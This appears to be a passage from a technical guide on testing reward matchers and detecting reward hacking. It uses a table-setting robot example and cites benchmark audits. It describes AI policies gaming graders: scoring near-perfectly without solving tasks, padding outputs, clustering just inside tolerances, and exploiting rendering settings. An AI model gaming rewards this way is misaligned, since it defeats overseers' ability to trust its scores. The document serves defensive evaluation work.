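The test needs two lists, one of wrong states and one of acceptable successes. The wrong states should include:

- the untouched starting state
- the target without the step that takes the most effort or risk
- the target with two objects in each other's places
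- a state in which two copies of an object share its duties
- the target with clutter added
- all of these under every viewpoint, lighting condition or rendering setting that the agent can influence

If $s(x,v)$ is the score of state $x$ under view $v$, the matcher passes when

$$\min_{g,\,v}\, s(g,v) \;>\; \max_{w,\,v}\, s(w,v),$$

where $g$ runs over the acceptable successes and $w$ over the wrong states. For the laid table, the first five wrong states are START, EMPTY CUP, SWAPPED, TWO CUPS and CLUTTERED. Suppose a guest would also accept a correct table with two spare cups at the far end, and that the perceiver sometimes reports the harmless relation "fork left of knife".

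| State | Recall, labels only | F1, one-to-one matching | Edit distance, unit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, two spare cups | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Correct, "fork left of knife" reported | 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| START | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| EMPTY CUP | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| SWAPPED | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| TWO CUPS | 1 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| CLUTTERED | 1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |

Recall fails because TWO CUPS and CLUTTERED score 1. Edit distance fails because EMPTY CUP scores higher than a correct table with two spare cups. F1 passes, but only by 0.02. If the perceiver output a second harmless relation, the correct table's score would drop to 0.83 and F1 would fail too.

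The viewing angle can change these results. If a jug stands behind a clear cup, the perceiver may output "water in cup" from one angle, and EMPTY CUP then scores 1. For a model that writes drawings, the equivalent test varies the canvas size and other settings that models have exploited.

The set of wrong states can also have gaps. Zhang and colleagues look for them by deleting one check at a time from a grader and seeing whether any of their spoiled solutions then passes. If a designer forgot to check "plate on mat", none of the five wrong tables would reveal the omission, because each has some other error that lowers its score. The set therefore needs, for each relation in the target, a state in which only that relation is wrong.

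A program can generate near misses, but a person has to label them because some may still be correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues altered reference solutions for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by cutting them short or corrupting their output files. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task, so only 10 were false matches.

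The list of successes matters as much as the list of failures, because a matcher that rejects everything has no false matches. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) found 11 wrong verdicts in 112 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and eight of them rejected good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined attempts that graders had marked as failures. In OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a desktop computer, the graders had rejected a valid alternative solution in 8 of 57 cases. In WorkArena, which also checks the final state with a program, the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 cases.

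A matcher that passes its tests can fail later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed since the benchmark's release. The whole set of tests is worth rerunning after any change to the perceiver, the target or the surroundings.

### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose a designer also scores 300 random wrong states and the matcher accepts none of them. If the true rate of false matches is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If the matcher accepts none of $n$ wrong states, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

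Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark in which an attempt passes only if its final state meets every required condition. Human reviewers failed 55 of the 420 attempts, and the benchmark passed none of those 55. Because that sample is small, the same bound shows that the true rate of false passes could still be about 5%.

The bound applies only to states drawn the same way as the sample. An untrained robot that gets each relation right one time in ten produces EMPTY CUP with probability $0.1^4 \times 0.9 = 0.00009$, so 300 random attempts have only a 2.7% chance of including it. A matcher whose only fault is that it always accepts EMPTY CUP would pass this test 97% of the time, and a trained robot might then leave the cup empty in every episode.

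The cases also have to be independent, and false matches tend to cluster. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 recorded attempts that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at one task. Suppose one target in a hundred has a flaw, and a designer scores 30 states for each of ten targets. There is a 90% chance that none of the 300 cases involves a flawed target.

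### Searching for false matches before training

Searching for the highest-scoring wrong states is more informative. For a small target graph, a program can do this exhaustively. The laid table has 150 possible relations, so 150 graphs differ from the target in one relation and 11,175 differ in two. A computer can score them all in moments, and a person then has to look only at those that score at least as high as the worst acceptable success.

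With one-to-one F1, that cutoff is 0.91. The search returns 145 graphs, each the correct table with one relation added. One adds the harmless "fork left of knife", and another adds "water on plate" and gets the same score. F1 passed the fixed set, so the set missed this failure. If the matcher ignores a list of harmless relations, the correct table scores 1 and a table with water on the plate still scores 0.91.

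Searching over graphs won't reveal a cracked plate. To find one, the designer needs real outputs, and the easiest way to get them is to sample the policy before training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tried this with small models that write Python programs. The reward came from a standard set of problems with about three tests each, and a second set with about 105 tests per problem served as the stricter check. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem and counted those that passed the reward's tests but failed the stricter ones.

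This count predicted well where training would reward false passes, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems. But it didn't measure how much those rewards harmed the model, and the harm appeared small. The share of false passes didn't grow over 400 steps of training, and the model did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new problems than one trained on the stricter tests. The stricter tests were also imperfect. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false passes and found that only about 48% were definitely wrong programs.

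Checking 16 samples catches common errors but can easily miss others. If a policy produces a certain false match one time in ten, there is a 19% chance that none of the 16 samples contains it. Sampling also can't catch false matches that the policy hasn't yet learned to produce.

The next step is to train a small policy on the matcher's score alone and inspect its highest-scoring outputs. The policy has to be competent enough to find an exploit. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their padding experiment with a weak starting model, training on the flawed checker lowered its true score by only 0.017, which could be chance. After they gave the same model more preparatory training, the drop was 0.087.

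*SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and found that when hacking starts depends on the training recipe and chance, as well as the model's initial tendency to hack. For example, hacking started sooner when the model made more attempts per problem. A pilot should therefore use the same settings as the real run and be repeated with several random seeds.

If the environment is software, a language model can search for the flaws. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used coding agents to look for flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. On nine, the agents found ways to get near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, alternating between search and repair cut the share of gameable tasks from almost 100% to under 10%. This took several rounds, so a designer should search again after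 each repair.

### Inspecting by hand

Someone has to decide whether the top-scoring states are really wrong, and this step takes the most work. Vaghasiya and colleagues had three experts review 496 attempts, which took 89 hours, or about 10.8 minutes per attempt. At that rate, 300 attempts would take 54 hours. A photograph of a table takes much less time to review than a long record of software actions, but a reviewer may need to watch a whole video to see whether the robot dropped the plate.

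Grouping the outputs by perceived graph saves time, because a policy that has found an exploit tends to repeat it. The reviewer should still look at several states from each group, in case some of the plates are cracked.

Reviewers shouldn't see the matcher's score. In *TeamBench* (2026), three language models judged whether 285 recorded runs had succeeded. Their agreement with each other was 0.74 when they could see the grader's verdict and 0.07 when they couldn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may be less influenced by the verdict than these models were, but hiding the score has no drawback.

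Model judges should see the state itself, not only the graph perceived from it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* used two model judges to look for good work that graders had wrongly failed. One judge found 14 cases with screenshots and 8 without, and the other found 10 with them and 6 without.

### Watching training

Once training starts, the most useful check is to compare the reward with a measure of success that training doesn't optimise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setting in which they could see this comparison clearly. They trained a model on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as praise for its own answer. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals both passed a threshold:

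- the average gap between the full reward and the judge's score without the bonus
- the share of the highest-scoring outputs that had the irrelevant feature

Hacking started in six of eight settings, at steps ranging from 68 to 478. In two of the six it started after step 450, so a run that shows no hacking by step 300 may still develop it later. After hacking started, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in all but one run, so checks need to be frequent.

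For the laid table, the independent measure could be a person's verdict on a sample of tables. A growing gap between the matcher's score and this measure doesn't by itself prove gaming. As a robot progresses from START to EMPTY CUP, its edit-distance score rises from 0.71 to 0.95 while its rate of complete success stays at zero, but it may still be on its way to the right table. A falling success rate is more worrying, though small samples are noisy. If 80% of 60 inspected tables are correct, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A measure can also fall for reasons other than gaming, such as a change of format, as may have happened with the table parser trained on tree edit distance.

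Tracking how much of the reward comes from incomplete states also helps. If the average score has levelled off at 0.95, the robot may be leaving the cup empty in every episode, in which case all of the reward comes from incomplete tables. Or it may be finishing 84 tables out of 100 and ruining the other 16 by spilling. The average is the same, but only 12% of the reward comes from incomplete tables, and the robot has probably reached the limit of its skill.

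A high share of reward from incomplete states is normal early on. If it stays high, the history of attempts helps explain why. A robot that used to pour successfully and then stopped trying has probably learned that pouring doesn't increase its reward, while one that has never poured may not have discovered how. To test whether it can pour, the designer can start a copy of the policy at EMPTY CUP and reward it only for filling the cup. If the copy learns quickly, lack of skill wasn't the obstacle.

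A flat reward doesn't mean the policy has stopped changing. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' replication runs, the reward for stating the right decision stayed close to 1 throughout, but the model's true score ended 0.094 below that of a model trained on the exact score.

Another sign of gaming is a policy that stops just inside the tolerance. If a fork may be up to 5 cm from its place and the errors were spread evenly over that disc, 19% of forks would lie in the outermost half centimetre. A much larger share suggests that the policy moves the fork only as far as the tolerance requires. But if episodes end as soon as the fork crosses the boundary, every fork will lie near the edge, whatever the policy has learned. A miscalibrated camera could also put all the forks 4.7 cm off. Training a copy with a tolerance of 3 cm can distinguish a camera error from an effect of the tolerance, because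 only errors caused by the tolerance will move to the new edge. The same check works for pass marks, where a gaming policy's scores may cluster just above the mark.

Measuring things the matcher ignores can reveal padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model on recall alone, the number of features it cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4 while its explanations shrank from 70 words to 60, so someone monitoring only length would have missed the increase. For a robot, such measures could include the number of objects moved and how hard the plate lands.

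A designer can also test the matcher on the policy's current outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that alters outputs during training and compares how much the score responds to changes in format with how much it responds to changes in meaning. In the laid table example, the designer could dim the lights and, separately, empty the cup. If dimming the lights changes the score more, the policy has an incentive to adjust the lighting.

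The absence of all these signs is only weak evidence of safety. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with exploitable tests and measured how well the models could predict what the tests would accept. This ability forecast later hacking while the visible rate of hacking was still low.

When a check finds a new false match, the designer can add it to the fixed set, repair the matcher, and resume training from a policy saved before the false match became common.

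### When the independent measure has the same blind spot

A measure that training doesn't optimise can still share the reward's errors, especially if both rely on the same camera. Computing recall alongside edit distance has this problem because both use the same perceived graph.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example from MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent submits a new entry, the software replies that it has executed the request, but no record changes. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent is never told about it. The grader relies on the success message, so it checks whether the agent sent the right request, not whether the record is right. A second grader that relied on the same message would give the same result.

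Bellibatlu and colleagues also found a fault in the tool code underlying τ²-bench's grader. A tool for adding mobile data is supposed to refuse if the customer's line is suspended, but that check had been disabled. In 1,120 test cases built around this fault, the grader rewarded every top-up of a suspended line and failed a repaired tool for refusing. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the fault, so running them would not have exposed it.

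The best independent measure therefore uses a different source of information. A scale under the cup can confirm without a camera that the cup holds water, and a person sitting at the table may notice a crack that neither the graph nor the scale records. The designer can test the measure on the same wrong states as the matcher. Training could exploit any wrong state that both accept, and the designer would not see the problem in either number.

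The measure also becomes less independent if the designer uses it to choose among policies. Picking the best of 50 saved versions by the scale's readings favours versions that happen to fool the scale, such as one that puts a fork in the cup. The designer can guard against this by hand-inspecting a final sample of tables that wasn't used for any earlier decision.
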